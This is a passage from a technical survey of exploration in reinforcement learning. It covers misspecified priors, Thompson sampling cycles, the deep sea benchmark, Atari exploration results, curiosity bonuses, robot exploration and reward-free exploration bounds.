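In Liu and Li's hard case, as with levers A and B, one lever is known and the other is either slightly better or slightly worse. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the uncertain lever is better, Thompson sampling tries it only about once in 100 rounds at first, so evidence arrives slowly. They conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little. But its average regret per round still goes to zero, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future may never try the uncertain lever.

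They also prove that the expected value of 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true world never changes. It follows that this probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its initial value. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to make an agent lose most of its belief in the truth, but this guarantee holds only if the agent's prior includes the truth.

### A seller who never settles

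*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) studies a seller who can charge a high or a low price. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) explains the example in terms of elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. The seller believes elasticity is the same at every price, but it is actually low at low prices and high at high prices.

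At the low price, the seller finds that customers respond little to price, assumes that this is true at every price, and raises the price. At the high price, it finds that customers respond strongly, so it lowers the price again. The cycle never ends because the data collected at each price favour switching to the other.

This seller cares only about its next profit and changes the price because its best guess has changed. Behaviour that looks like endless exploration can come from an agent that isn't seeking information. Esponda and colleagues add that in some of Nyarko's examples the fraction of time spent at each price settles down even though the price keeps changing.

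### Four outcomes for Thompson sampling

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify everything that can happen to Thompson sampling with two actions and two models, when both models may be wrong. Apart from exact ties, there are four cases:

- In the agreement case, both models recommend the same action. The agent always takes it and never finds out whether the other action is better.
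- In the self-confirming case, each model's recommended action produces data that favour that model. The agent becomes certain of one of them, and early luck decides which.
- Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, so the agent becomes certain of that model.
- In the self-defeating case, each model's recommended action produces data that favour the other model. Beliefs fluctuate forever.

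Suppose a seller with no production costs believes that average demand at price p is either 12 − p or 8 − p, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. The seller is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. The table shows what happens under three possible true demand curves.

| True average demand | Revenue at 6 | Revenue at 4 | Model favoured by sales at 6 | Model favoured by sales at 4 | Long-run result |
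|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 27 | 22 | High demand | Low demand | Self-confirming: settles on 6 or 4 |
| 17 − 2p | 30 | 36 | High demand | High demand | Uniform dominance: settles on 6 |
| 15 − 2p | 18 | 28 | Low demand | High demand | Self-defeating: never settles |

If true demand is 15 − 2p, a seller that charges 6 sells 3 units on average. Its high-demand model predicts 6 and its low-demand model predicts 2, so it comes to favour the low-demand model and cuts the price to 4. At that price it sells 7 units on average, while the models predict 8 and 4, so it comes to favour the high-demand model and raises the price to 6 again. A typical observation shifts the odds by a factor of about 55 against the model the seller has just acted on. In the long run, the seller charges each price half the time and earns 23 per round, compared with 28 if it always charged 4.

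Converging on one model can be just as costly. If true demand is 17 − 2p, the seller becomes certain of the high-demand model and charges 6 forever, although 4 would bring in 20% more. Dai and colleagues list the long-run regret under uniform dominance as zero, but that is correct only if the better-fitting model also leads to the better action.

Endless fluctuation among many models is probably rare. In the example, if demand really falls by 2 units for each unit of price, the self-defeating case requires a true intercept between 14 and 16. More generally, an agent can keep fluctuating among all its models only if the evidence can balance them all against one another. Dai and colleagues calculate that randomly drawn evidence could do this with probability 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. The agent usually eliminates some models, though it may keep fluctuating among the rest.

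Cycling also depends on having only a few models to choose from. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems with continuous actions and unknowns, where one number summarises the agent's beliefs. Suppose the seller considers every possible intercept but still assumes that demand falls by 1 unit for each unit of price. If true demand is 15 − 2p, it will settle on an intercept of 10 and a price of 5. It then sells the 5 units it expects, so it sees no evidence against its model. It earns 25, although a price of 3.75 would earn 28.1.

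### What carries over to agents that calculate the value of information

Which model the evidence favours depends on the true world and the agent's models, not on the rule the agent uses to choose actions. If sales at 6 favour the low-demand model, they do so for any seller with these two models. Dai and colleagues point out that under any rule that always gives both actions some chance, beliefs tend to move towards or away from certainty in the same way. The exact probability of settling on each model and the share of time spent on each action are specific to Thompson sampling.

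In the pricing example, full Bayesian planning wouldn't stop the cycle. Under the seller's models, every price reveals the same amount about the intercept, so the seller never has to give up revenue to learn. It charges 6 when the high-demand model is more likely and 4 when it isn't. By the definition of satiation used so far, this seller is satiated from the start, even though its price never settles.

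The value of information matters when a different price might reveal nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller who can charge a high, middle or low price and considers two models. In one model, the high price earns 1 and the low price earns −3, and in the other these payoffs are swapped. In both, the middle price earns 0 and does not help the seller tell the models apart. In fact, the high and low prices each earn −1.3, and the middle price earns −0.3.

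At either outer price, the true profit is closer to −3 than to 1, so the seller comes to doubt the model under which that price looked best. When both models look equally likely, an outer price has an expected profit of −1. The seller must then decide whether to give up 1 unit for a while in the hope of earning an extra 1 forever. If its discount rate is above 6/σ², where σ measures the noise, it eventually settles on the middle price, which is in fact the best one. If its discount rate is lower, it never settles and keeps earning 1 less per unit of time.

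This task-driven agent never reaches satiation, even though it has at most one bit to learn. The information budget doesn't prevent this because it limits only the gains an agent should expect *under its own prior*. Each time the evidence pushes this seller back into doubt, it again expects a little more experimenting to settle the question. The limit on total loss for an agent that gives up a fixed amount of reward per bit fails in the same way. The seller keeps experimenting because it is patient, though patience protects an agent with a correct prior from stopping too early.

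### When a neural network estimates the uncertainty

Neural networks rarely keep an exact posterior. Many predict only the next outcome, and *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) explains why that isn't enough. A fair coin and a coin with two identical but unknown faces both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. One toss reveals what is on both faces of the second coin, but it reveals nothing new about the fair coin. A designer can't distinguish these cases using a network that gives only the probability of the next toss.

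The same gap can cause either kind of exploration error. Suppose a network has learned, with no remaining uncertainty, that lever A pays 50% of the time and lever C pays 60%. If the agent simulates one pull of each and picks the lever with the better result, breaking ties at random, it will choose A on 45% of pulls forever. This happens because the agent treats the randomness in the payouts as uncertainty it could reduce by exploring.

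If the agent averages a thousand separate guesses about the next pull to reduce the noise, it also averages away its real uncertainty. With levers A and B and a prior of 0.2 that B is good, the average for B is close to 0.35, so the agent almost never tries B.

Cai and colleagues have the network generate a long sequence of future pulls, with each prediction taking the earlier generated results into account. In about 20% of these sequences, B pays around three-quarters of the time, so an agent that picks the lever with the highest generated average behaves like Thompson sampling. For lever C, every long sequence averages about 0.6, and the agent stops trying A. They prove that the agent's regret stays small if the network predicts such sequences well, and the method explored effectively in a partly simulated news-recommendation task.

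The network still has to predict well over many steps, and two language-model agents from 2025 show how hard it can be to know whether it does. Arumugam and Griffiths's agent kept treating impossible movements as possible after the evidence should have ruled them out. Rentschler and Roberts's agent seems to explore because its predictions are unsettled, and they could settle while there is still something useful to learn.

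### What the remedies do to satiation

Broadening the prior can end some cycles. If the seller also treats the slope of demand as unknown, it can infer from average sales of 3 at price 6 and 7 at price 4 that demand is 15 − 2p, and set the best price. With the narrower prior, the seller kept cycling on the same data. Ideally, the prior gives the truth some probability, which researchers call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* achieves this for theoretical agents that are part of the world they predict, using a prior that covers every computable universe.

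But a broader prior gives each possibility less probability and leaves more to learn. With 100 equally likely worlds, the true one starts at 1%, and Liu and Li's results show that this can make exploration slow. Satiation may come later, or it may come too early if each possibility looks too unlikely to be worth testing. Breadth also doesn't help against the dogmatic prior.

Designers can instead estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, an agent faced 10,000 related tasks, each with six levers and ten pulls. After acting at random in the first 5,000, it had learned which levers tended to be good together, and it did almost as well as an agent with the correct prior. The performance of an agent that learned only each lever's average levelled off much lower. This method adds a long period of exploration whose length is set by the designer rather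 than by the value of information. It also assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

Another option is to check the model's predictions against what happens. For the seller with true demand 15 − 2p, average sales after 25 rounds at price 6 would be about five standard errors from the nearer prediction, so its models would fail the check quickly. The designer has to build in the check, because an agent that assigns zero probability to other models expects to gain nothing from it. When the models fail, exploration has to restart, but they can't be used to calculate the value of new information.

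Checks work less well on agents that have stopped exploring. The seller that settles on a price of 5 passes every test at that price, and an agent with a dogmatic prior predicts perfectly as long as it follows the policy that the prior favors.

Forced exploration can supply the missing evidence. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, or making it optimistic. If hell isn't real, one forced deviation that earns any reward is enough to free the agent from its false belief. But forced exploration makes the agent give up reward for experiments it considers worthless, so it is no longer satiable in the strict sense unless the designer ends the experiments. If a real trap exists, a forced experiment may also be fatal.

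More data don't fix a wrong set of models, though. Suppose true demand is 7.5 − 0.5p and the seller has settled on a price of 4. Forcing it to charge 6 in one round out of 20 gives some evidence for the high-demand model, but the other 19 rounds outweigh it. The seller remains certain of the low-demand model unless it also compares actual revenue at the two prices.

An agent can get evidence by deferring to a mentor instead of experimenting itself. If the mentor presses the right button and gets a reward, the agent learns that hell isn't real. But an agent that asks for help only when it expects a higher return would refuse to hand over control, because it would expect the mentor's deviation to lead to hell. The rule for asking therefore can't depend on expected return alone. Cohen and colleagues' Mentee asks in proportion to expected information gain, which is positive here as long as the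 agent thinks its mentor might deviate. With ε = 0.01, the agent has about 0.08 bits to learn about whether hell is real.

An agent with a wrong set of models may make such requests too rarely or never stop making them. A seller that is certain of a false model expects to learn nothing, so it doesn't ask. A seller in the self-defeating case keeps becoming uncertain again, so it keeps asking. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, but the prices 4 and 6 soon become familiar, so it would stop asking while its model was still wrong.

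## How task-driven exploration performs when rewards are rare

Rewards are sparse when almost everything an agent can do earns the same reward, usually zero. An agent that needs 50 correct moves to earn its first reward gets the same return for 49 correct moves as for none. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that has led to more reward, so it has nothing to strengthen until the agent succeeds by chance.

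Sparse rewards are the main reason designers add curiosity bonuses, which give the agent something to pursue before it finds a reward. A task-driven agent will look for a distant reward only if it believes one may exist. An exact Bayes-optimal agent has such beliefs from the start, because its prior covers where rewards might be. A neural network trained on reward usually doesn't, and if it predicts a return of zero for everything, it will also estimate that information has no value.

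### Counting episodes in the deep sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a grid of N rows and N columns called the deep sea. The agent's boat starts in the top left corner, and each move takes it down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts N moves. The agent opens a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time. The chest contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each is equally likely, and the contents never change. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N. Every square has two buttons, and the agent doesn't know at first which one moves it right.

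An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability 1/2^N per episode. For N = 50, it needs 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. The best plan is to move right wherever the agent knows how and to guess everywhere else. After a wrong guess, the agent can't reach the chest in that episode, but it has learned the buttons of one more square. An agent following this plan guesses wrong on about 25 of the 50 squares, so it opens the chest after about 26 episodes.

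| How the agent explores | Average episodes to open the chest, N = 50 |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.1 quadrillion |
| Always the action that looks best | Never |
| Looking one step ahead for information | Never |
| Sampling a plausible world before each episode | Fewer than 100 |
| The best plan | About 26 |

The one-step agent fails for the same reason that the knowledge gradient never tries lever B. Once it knows what the buttons in the first square do, moving right carries a penalty and brings no benefit until many moves later. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for behaviour that accounts for such later opportunities to learn.

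This problem is easy for an exact Bayes-optimal agent. The search reduces its reward by about 0.13 in total, but knowing what is in the chest raises its expected reward by 0.495 in every later episode, so a single later episode makes up for the loss. If the agent instead believed there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance of treasure, the expected gain would still make up for the loss over about 130 further episodes.

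The plan is fast because the agent already knows the layout of the grid and the position of the chest. If it knew only that one sequence of 50 button presses earned a reward, with no hints along the way, even a Bayes-optimal agent would need about 560 trillion attempts on average, and curiosity wouldn't help. Sparse rewards are manageable only if the environment has some structure that the agent knows or can discover.

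### Giving a neural network a prior

A deep reinforcement learner typically trains a network to predict the return from each action. In the deep sea, every return before the agent opens the chest is zero or slightly negative, so the agent learns to avoid moving right. A designer can train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. But if the networks all fit the same zeros, they may also all predict zero for squares the agent has never visited. The agent then stops seeking information before it has found any reward.

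A common remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels out these functions where the agent has data, but elsewhere the networks' predictions still differ, and some networks predict a reward in the far corner. The random functions therefore act as a prior. An agent called Bootstrapped DQN picks one network at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so a network that predicts this reward can steer the boat all the way to the chest.

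The deep sea problem has become a standard test. Of the agents tried on it in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), only Bootstrapped DQN scored well. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), agents with 20 small networks handled large grids, using either an approximation to Thompson sampling or a related Bayesian rule called K-learning. Soft Q-learning, which varies its actions without tracking its uncertainty, did not handle them.

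Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, compared novelty bonuses with methods that sample from an approximate posterior. They tuned each method separately and used grids from 10 to 50 squares wide. Sampling did well when every move worked as intended, but much worse when each move towards the chest could fail with probability 1/N, where N is the grid's width. At that failure rate, even a perfect agent reaches the chest in only about 36% of episodes on the largest grid.

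Only TDU, the paper's own method, was close to optimal in both versions. It gives the agent a bonus when an ensemble of networks disagrees about how the transition just seen should change the estimate of the return. One set of networks learns from the task reward alone, and another learns from the reward plus the bonus. For each episode, the agent uses a network from one of the two sets. Because the bonus depends on uncertainty about the return, not about the world in general, a new observation brings little bonus once the networks agree that it leads to no reward. Without the random functions, a larger bonus helped but never brought TDU to full performance.

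*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) brings the ratio of squared regret to information into deep learning. It also estimates how noisy each action's returns are and treats actions with very noisy returns as less informative.

In meta-reinforcement learning, early training can discourage exploration, as it did for Norman and Clune's network. Two methods from 2021 address this problem. DREAM first trains an agent that is told which task it faces, and keeps only the information in that description that the agent needs. It then rewards a second policy for discovering the same information by exploring. HyperX adds novelty bonuses during training for unfamiliar combinations of a state and a belief. These bonuses help the agent learn nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour, and it doesn't need them after training.

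### Records on hard Atari games

Most of the evidence for novelty bonuses comes from a few Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, an agent must make about 70 correct decisions to get the first key, and it can easily lose a life.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple bonus, usually called RND. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each screen, and the bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens. RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level. Later papers give its score as 8,152 or 10,070, compared with 4,753 for an average person.

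Go-Explore then scored 43,791 by keeping an archive of places it had reached, returning to one of them and exploring from there.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, have since overtaken both. Their search works as follows:

1. Many copies of the game run in parallel, with mostly random actions, and the program regularly saves their states.
2. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the state of the current winner. The winner is the surviving copy with the most points, and RND's measure of novelty breaks ties.
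3. If every copy in a group fails, they all go back to earlier saved states.
4. After the search, a network learns to play from near the end of the best runs, then from earlier and earlier starting points.

| Game | RND | BYOL-Hindsight, a curiosity bonus designed to cope with noise | Go-Explore | Mhammedi and Cohan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | About 14,500 | 43,791 | 196,312 |
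| Pitfall! | −3 | About 16,200 | 6,945 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | About 2,300 | 2,281 | 6,436 |

This search ranks states by points and uses novelty only to break ties. But when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, exploration failed. Rewards are so rare here that most copies are tied on points most of the time, so the search needs another way to choose where to explore next.

The first two columns are a poor comparison because those agents always had to start from the beginning and couldn't return to a saved state. Go-Explore does use saved states, but it explored a version of the games without random variation in the controls. Mhammedi and Cohan also took the competing methods' scores from other papers and turned off the clock in Pitfall! during the search. The gap on Montezuma's Revenge is probably too large for these differences to explain. But the results only show what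 the search can do in a simulator, and a physical robot can't return to a saved state after it breaks something.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested Wayfarer, an agent that plays a single game without reloading. It learns skills by rewarding itself for movement along slowly changing features of the game that it can control, such as its position in a building. The network that controls when skills are used learns only from the game's score, so curiosity gives the agent more actions to choose from without changing its goal.

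In Private Eye, one of these skills could lead the agent to a gun it needed after only 6% of training. Reaching the gun without the skill takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. Across ten hard games, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of the human level. It did better than two established agents that also learn from a single game, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model and plays several copies at once. Without the skills, its median score halfway through training was less than half as high. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent relied on skills when it first entered a room and switched to single moves as the room became familiar, although nobody had programmed it to.

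None of the agents scored above zero on Pitfall!, while the search that used saved states scored 101,972. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to depend on being able to return to promising places.

### When a score is not a comparison

Flennerhag and colleagues also tested TDU on Atari by adding it to an agent called R2D2. The table compares R2D2 with and without TDU to RND and to Never Give Up, another novelty-based method.

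| Game | Average person | R2D2, no bonus | RND | Never Give Up | R2D2 with TDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,061 | 10,070 | 10,400 | 5,233 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 8,400 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,323 | 8,666 | 100,000 | 40,544 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,787 | 3,282 | 4,900 | 14,712 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,971 | 1,859 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 15,680 | 3,906 | 14,100 | 13,000 |

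The results are as expected from a bonus for uncertainty about the return. TDU does best on Solaris and Venture but finds no reward in Pitfall!, where the agent has to explore a large area before it has any returns to be uncertain about. Novelty bonuses do best on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. On Gravitar, the agent without a bonus does better than all the agents with one.

Only the two R2D2 columns are a fair test, since those agents share a design and trained for the same 20 billion steps. Flennerhag and colleagues warn that the other methods differ in training, computing power and architecture. The number of training steps can greatly affect the score. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a reimplementation of Never Give Up scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps, although the published score for Never Give Up is 10,400. In the same test, a bonus for learning progress began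 to make headway within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

Giving two exploration methods equal budgets doesn't always reveal why one does better. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new exploration signal with Go-Explore over 200 random seeds and 15 million steps. The signal is based on the topology of the places the agent has reached, but the method also gives extra credit for doors and keys, so we can't tell from these runs whether the topology caused the improvement on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers say they would need to add the same door and key cues to Go-Explore to find out, and they haven't run that test.

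### Bonuses that fade as the agent learns

Some recent Bayesian methods use a bonus that disappears as the posterior sharpens. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out that adding a bonus to an estimated reward can mislead an agent if the estimate itself is unreliable. Their agent replaces part of the estimate instead. For each action in each state, it plans with the reward

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty,

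where P is the current uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. Suppose uncertainty starts at 1 and falls as 1/√N with the number of visits N. After four visits, the agent gives equal weight to the estimated reward and its own uncertainty. After 100 visits, the estimate has 90% of the weight, and the uncertainty term adds only 0.01.

The uncertainty term falls as 1/N, and Kolter and Ng found that a bonus falling at this rate can fade too soon. Ma and Lee still prove that their agent's regret is close to the best achievable in the long run if the designer scales up the uncertainty enough for the problem. They also prove that the agent can keep choosing the worse of two levers indefinitely if its prior is wrong and too certain.

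The tests of EUBRL used two classic problems, Chain and Loop. In Chain, the large reward is at the end of a row of five states, and actions sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. In Loop, one circuit gives a reward of 2 per lap and another gives 1, but any wrong move on the better circuit sends the agent back to the start. The table shows average returns over 1,000 steps. The maximum return in Loop is 400.

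| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with current beliefs, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Bonus added to the reward (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

The agent in the first row plans as if its beliefs will never change, so it gives information no value. Its result is therefore not evidence against exploring for reward alone. The table has no Bayes-optimal agent. The nearest is BEETLE, an older method that approximates the Bayes-optimal plan, but it scored only 1,754 on Chain, and having the right objective helps little if the approximation is poor.

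Ma and Lee also designed a harder problem, LazyChain. The agent starts in the middle of a row and receives a penalty of 1 for most moves, but none for standing still. The reward at the left end only just offsets the penalties for getting there, while the reward at the right end is large enough to make the trip worthwhile. An agent that stops exploring early either stays where it is or settles for the left end. EUBRL solved this problem more reliably than the other methods, even when one move in five went the wrong way.

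On the deep sea task, a version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved every noisy grid. Thompson sampling did poorly on large grids, even though related methods had done well in earlier tests. Ma and Lee suggest that it samples too often and keeps fluctuating near a solution. Their definition of success is also stricter. The agent must match the optimal policy exactly for several episodes in a row, whereas Flennerhag and colleagues measured average regret, which allows an occasional lapse.

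These comparisons are fairer than the ones on Atari because the Bayesian methods had the same kinds of prior and Ma and Lee tuned each method. However, they designed one of the tests themselves, and every environment was small enough for the agent to keep a separate record of each state. Estimating this kind of uncertainty well in large neural networks is still an open problem.

Caron and colleagues, who proved that information-gain bonuses fade, combine such a bonus with planning. Their agent simulates possible futures and can seek information many steps away, while earlier methods often rewarded only the information gained in the next step. The researchers report that their agent clearly outperformed other methods on tasks with sparse rewards.

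A fading bonus keeps curiosity from permanently distorting the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't make the agent selective while it lasts. An EUBRL agent starts out uncertain about every part of its environment, including parts irrelevant to the task, and has to visit them before the uncertainty falls. This hardly matters in the deep sea, because the grid is small and exploring it leads to the chest. In a large building with one useful room, such exploration could waste most of the agent's time.

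### Turning curiosity down

Curiosity bonuses tend to slow an agent down when the task already provides frequent rewards. MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, from 2022, gives the example of a racing game. A curious agent does well if it only learns the result at the end, but an agent without curiosity learns faster if every coin and jump earns a reward. The curious agent spends time on things that are interesting but don't help it win.

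Researchers developed an algorithm that increases an agent's curiosity when rewards give it little guidance and suppresses that curiosity when they give enough. In tests on more than 60 games, the algorithm did well both when rewards gave enough guidance and when they didn't, whereas earlier methods had done well in only one of these cases. Designers also don't have to tune the weight of the curiosity bonus for each game.

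Such an agent uses the supply of reward as a rough guide to the value of information, but the two don't always match. An agent that receives a steady reward from a mediocre lever has plenty of guidance, but may still gain a lot by trying another. In the opposite case, an agent that knows that nothing in its environment will ever give a reward has no reason to explore.

### Telling a robot what to be curious about

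Random exploration is inefficient for robots, and much of what their cameras capture is irrelevant to the task. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a description of the task to decide what is relevant. If the task is to open a microwave door, a language model identifies the door handle, and a vision model marks it in each camera image. The robot's network learns to predict these marks. The robot receives a bonus when the prediction is poor, which encourages it to find unfamiliar views of the handle.

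Mao and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks with sparse rewards, such as turning a knob and lifting a block. With marks from the vision model, it had the highest success rate on every task except opening a cabinet. A method related to RND that rewarded novelty in the whole image did not help and often made learning worse. On a real robot arm, Mao and colleagues' method succeeded 80% of the time.

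Comparing it with the agents that saw only the camera image is somewhat unfair, because they had no task description and no marks. But one competing agent that received both the marks and a general novelty bonus also did worse on most tasks. The description tells the robot where a reward is likely to be, as the known position of the chest did for the agent in the deep sea. If the language model named the wrong object, the bonus would lead the robot to the wrong place.

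*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits a robot's curiosity to physical quantities, such as friction or mass, that it can learn from a reasonable amount of data. Many other quantities affect the robot's observations too little to be learned this way. The method identifies the learnable quantities, rewards the robot for learning about them, and corrects for the influence of the rest. In simulated and real tests, selecting the quantities improved performance by 35%, and correcting for the rest improved it by 22%.

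Despite the title, this method selects what the robot can learn, which isn't always what matters to the task. It would stop a robot from trying to measure something its sensors can't detect, but not from carefully measuring the mass of a box it never has to move. The robot's objective also includes the task reward, which limits how much time it spends on such measurements, but the designer has to choose how to balance that reward against learning.

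### Exploration in training language models

Language models face sparse rewards when only the final answer to a long problem is scored. A bonus for unpredictable text would be easy to exploit, because a model can produce endless new strings, just as an agent with a remote control for a noisy television can keep producing new images. A useful bonus would have to distinguish a new approach to the problem from new wording.

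Mhammedi and Cohan suggest applying their search to language models, since returning to a saved state only requires restoring the earlier text. Existing systems develop several partial answers in parallel and copy the promising ones, typically using a model that scores each step. Mhammedi and Cohan propose replacing those scores with a measure of uncertainty.

Exploration can also seek information about what people want. Human judgements of a model's answers are expensive, so it matters which answers people compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses information-directed sampling to choose them. A reward model with about nine billion parameters predicts people's preferences, and an ensemble of 100 much smaller networks estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The system uses that uncertainty to choose which answers to show people. The information concerns the reward the language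 model is being trained to earn, and the model gets no bonus for novelty.

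## Preparing for unknown or changing tasks: reward-free exploration

An agent that learns only what its current task requires may be unprepared when the task changes. It can prepare by learning more, but it then gives up reward now for tasks it may never face.

### When the favourite sells out

The shop in the earlier example could ignore its customer's ranking of the products, worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because displaying everything always earned 1. Suppose it has 11 products and knows only the favourite. The favourite sells out, and from then on the shop can show only one product per round. If many rounds remain, it should look for the second favourite, which is worth 1/2 per round. If it tries the ten remaining products in random order, it makes 4.5 wrong trials on average. A wrong product is worth 0.169 on average, so each wrong trial loses 0.331 compared with showing the second favourite,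 and the whole search loses about 1.49.

The shop could have found the second favourite in advance by leaving the favourite out of the full display for one round, losing 0.5. This is worthwhile if the chance of the change is above 0.5/1.49, or about 34%. With 100 products, the shop would lose about 22.7 in the later search, so a chance of just over 2% would be enough.

Learning the third favourite as well is much harder to justify. With 11 products, it loses another 0.67 and helps only if the top two both sell out. The search would then lose about 0.74, so learning the third favourite is worthwhile only if the chance of both selling out is above 90%.

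A Bayes-optimal agent makes these calculations only if its prior allows for the change. If it is certain that the favourite will never sell out, it does not consider the second favourite. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects the experiment to save 0.75 and lose 0.5, so it runs the experiment. A shop with a curiosity bonus of 0.2 per bit would also learn the second favourite, but it would do so even if nothing could ever sell out. It would then stop, because the next experiment would earn a bonus of only 0.63 for a loss of 0.67.

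### Collecting data for any reward

Reward-free exploration prepares an agent for every task it could face in an environment. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into an exploration phase without rewards and a planning phase without further data. Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there as reliably as possible.
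2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and follows it, choosing a random action at the target state, and records what happens.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition by counting.
4. Once someone supplies a reward function, the agent plans with the estimated probabilities.

The agent can ignore states it could hardly ever reach. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the loss of return the designer will accept. There are SH combinations of a state and a step, and an error at any of them can affect at most H units of reward. The agent can leave out any combination that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), because all such combinations together contribute at most ε/2 to the loss.

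Jin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed grows at most as S²AH⁵/ε² and at least as S²AH²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. A single known task requires SAH²/ε² episodes, so preparing for every task takes about S times as much data.

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with roughly equal probability, and half the rooms will contain a prize. If the agent knows in advance which half, it has to estimate only one number, the chance of reaching a prize. After n tries, its typical error is about 0.5/√n. But if someone places the prizes after seeing the agent's estimates, they can choose the rooms whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. These small errors add up to about 4/√n. To get the error down to 0.05, the agent needs 100 tries in the first case and 6,400 in the second.

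A finite list of tasks is much easier to prepare for than rewards chosen to exploit an agent's errors, which few designers would choose. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) prove that the number of episodes needed for N tasks grows at most as log(N)SAH⁵/ε². Going from ten tasks to a thousand therefore triples this bound, whereas learning each task separately would take 100 times as much data.

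Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent exploring for one task may neglect regions that matter to another. Their agent sets every reward to zero and adds a bonus for each action in each state, which shrinks the more often the agent tries that action there. This curiosity bonus is a tool for collecting data needed for later tasks.

### What the newer bounds change

In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove that when transition probabilities can differ from step to step, every method that prepares for any reward needs at least S²AH³/ε² episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The best existing method matches this bound, which settles how the number of episodes depends on H. The table compares this with easier goals in the same setting.

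| What the agent prepares for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One known task | SAH³/ε² |
| A moderately long list of possible tasks | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| Any reward at all | S²AH³/ε² |

The second row is the guarantee for Ridel and Cohen's method. At high accuracy, the first term dominates, and exploring for the whole list takes little more data than exploring for a single task. But with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the second term is larger unless ε is below 0.001. At ε = 0.1, it is about 4 billion, which is no better than the bound for any reward. The guarantee is still a large improvement on *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which has the same first term but a second term so large that the first dominates only when ε is below about 0.00000000002.

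The extra factor of S arises when the agent has to learn about each state separately. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that it disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of known features of the state and action.

Reward-free exploration makes an agent seek far more information than any one task needs, but it stops after a number of episodes that the designer can calculate in advance from S, A, H and ε. This number doesn't depend on what the information is worth, so the agent collects the same amount of data whether it will later face a thousand tasks or none. Halving ε quadruples the data, and if the agent can always discover new states, the formula gives no stopping point.

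Preparing an agent for every task can also lead it to do damage. In the first step of Jin and colleagues' method, the agent learns to reach every state as reliably as it can, including states in which it would break something. The bounds leave out this damage because they count only episodes and assume that each one begins afresh. A designer who can list the likely tasks therefore has good reason to prepare the agent for only those.

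### Evidence that is better for every decision

When the task is unknown, it isn't obvious how to compare two ways of exploring. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare sources of evidence that doesn't depend on the task. One source is at least as good as another if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the truth. Any decision-maker would then do at least as well with the first source, whatever their prior and payoffs. Two trials of a lever are at least as good as one in this sense, because anyone who has seen both results can ignore one.

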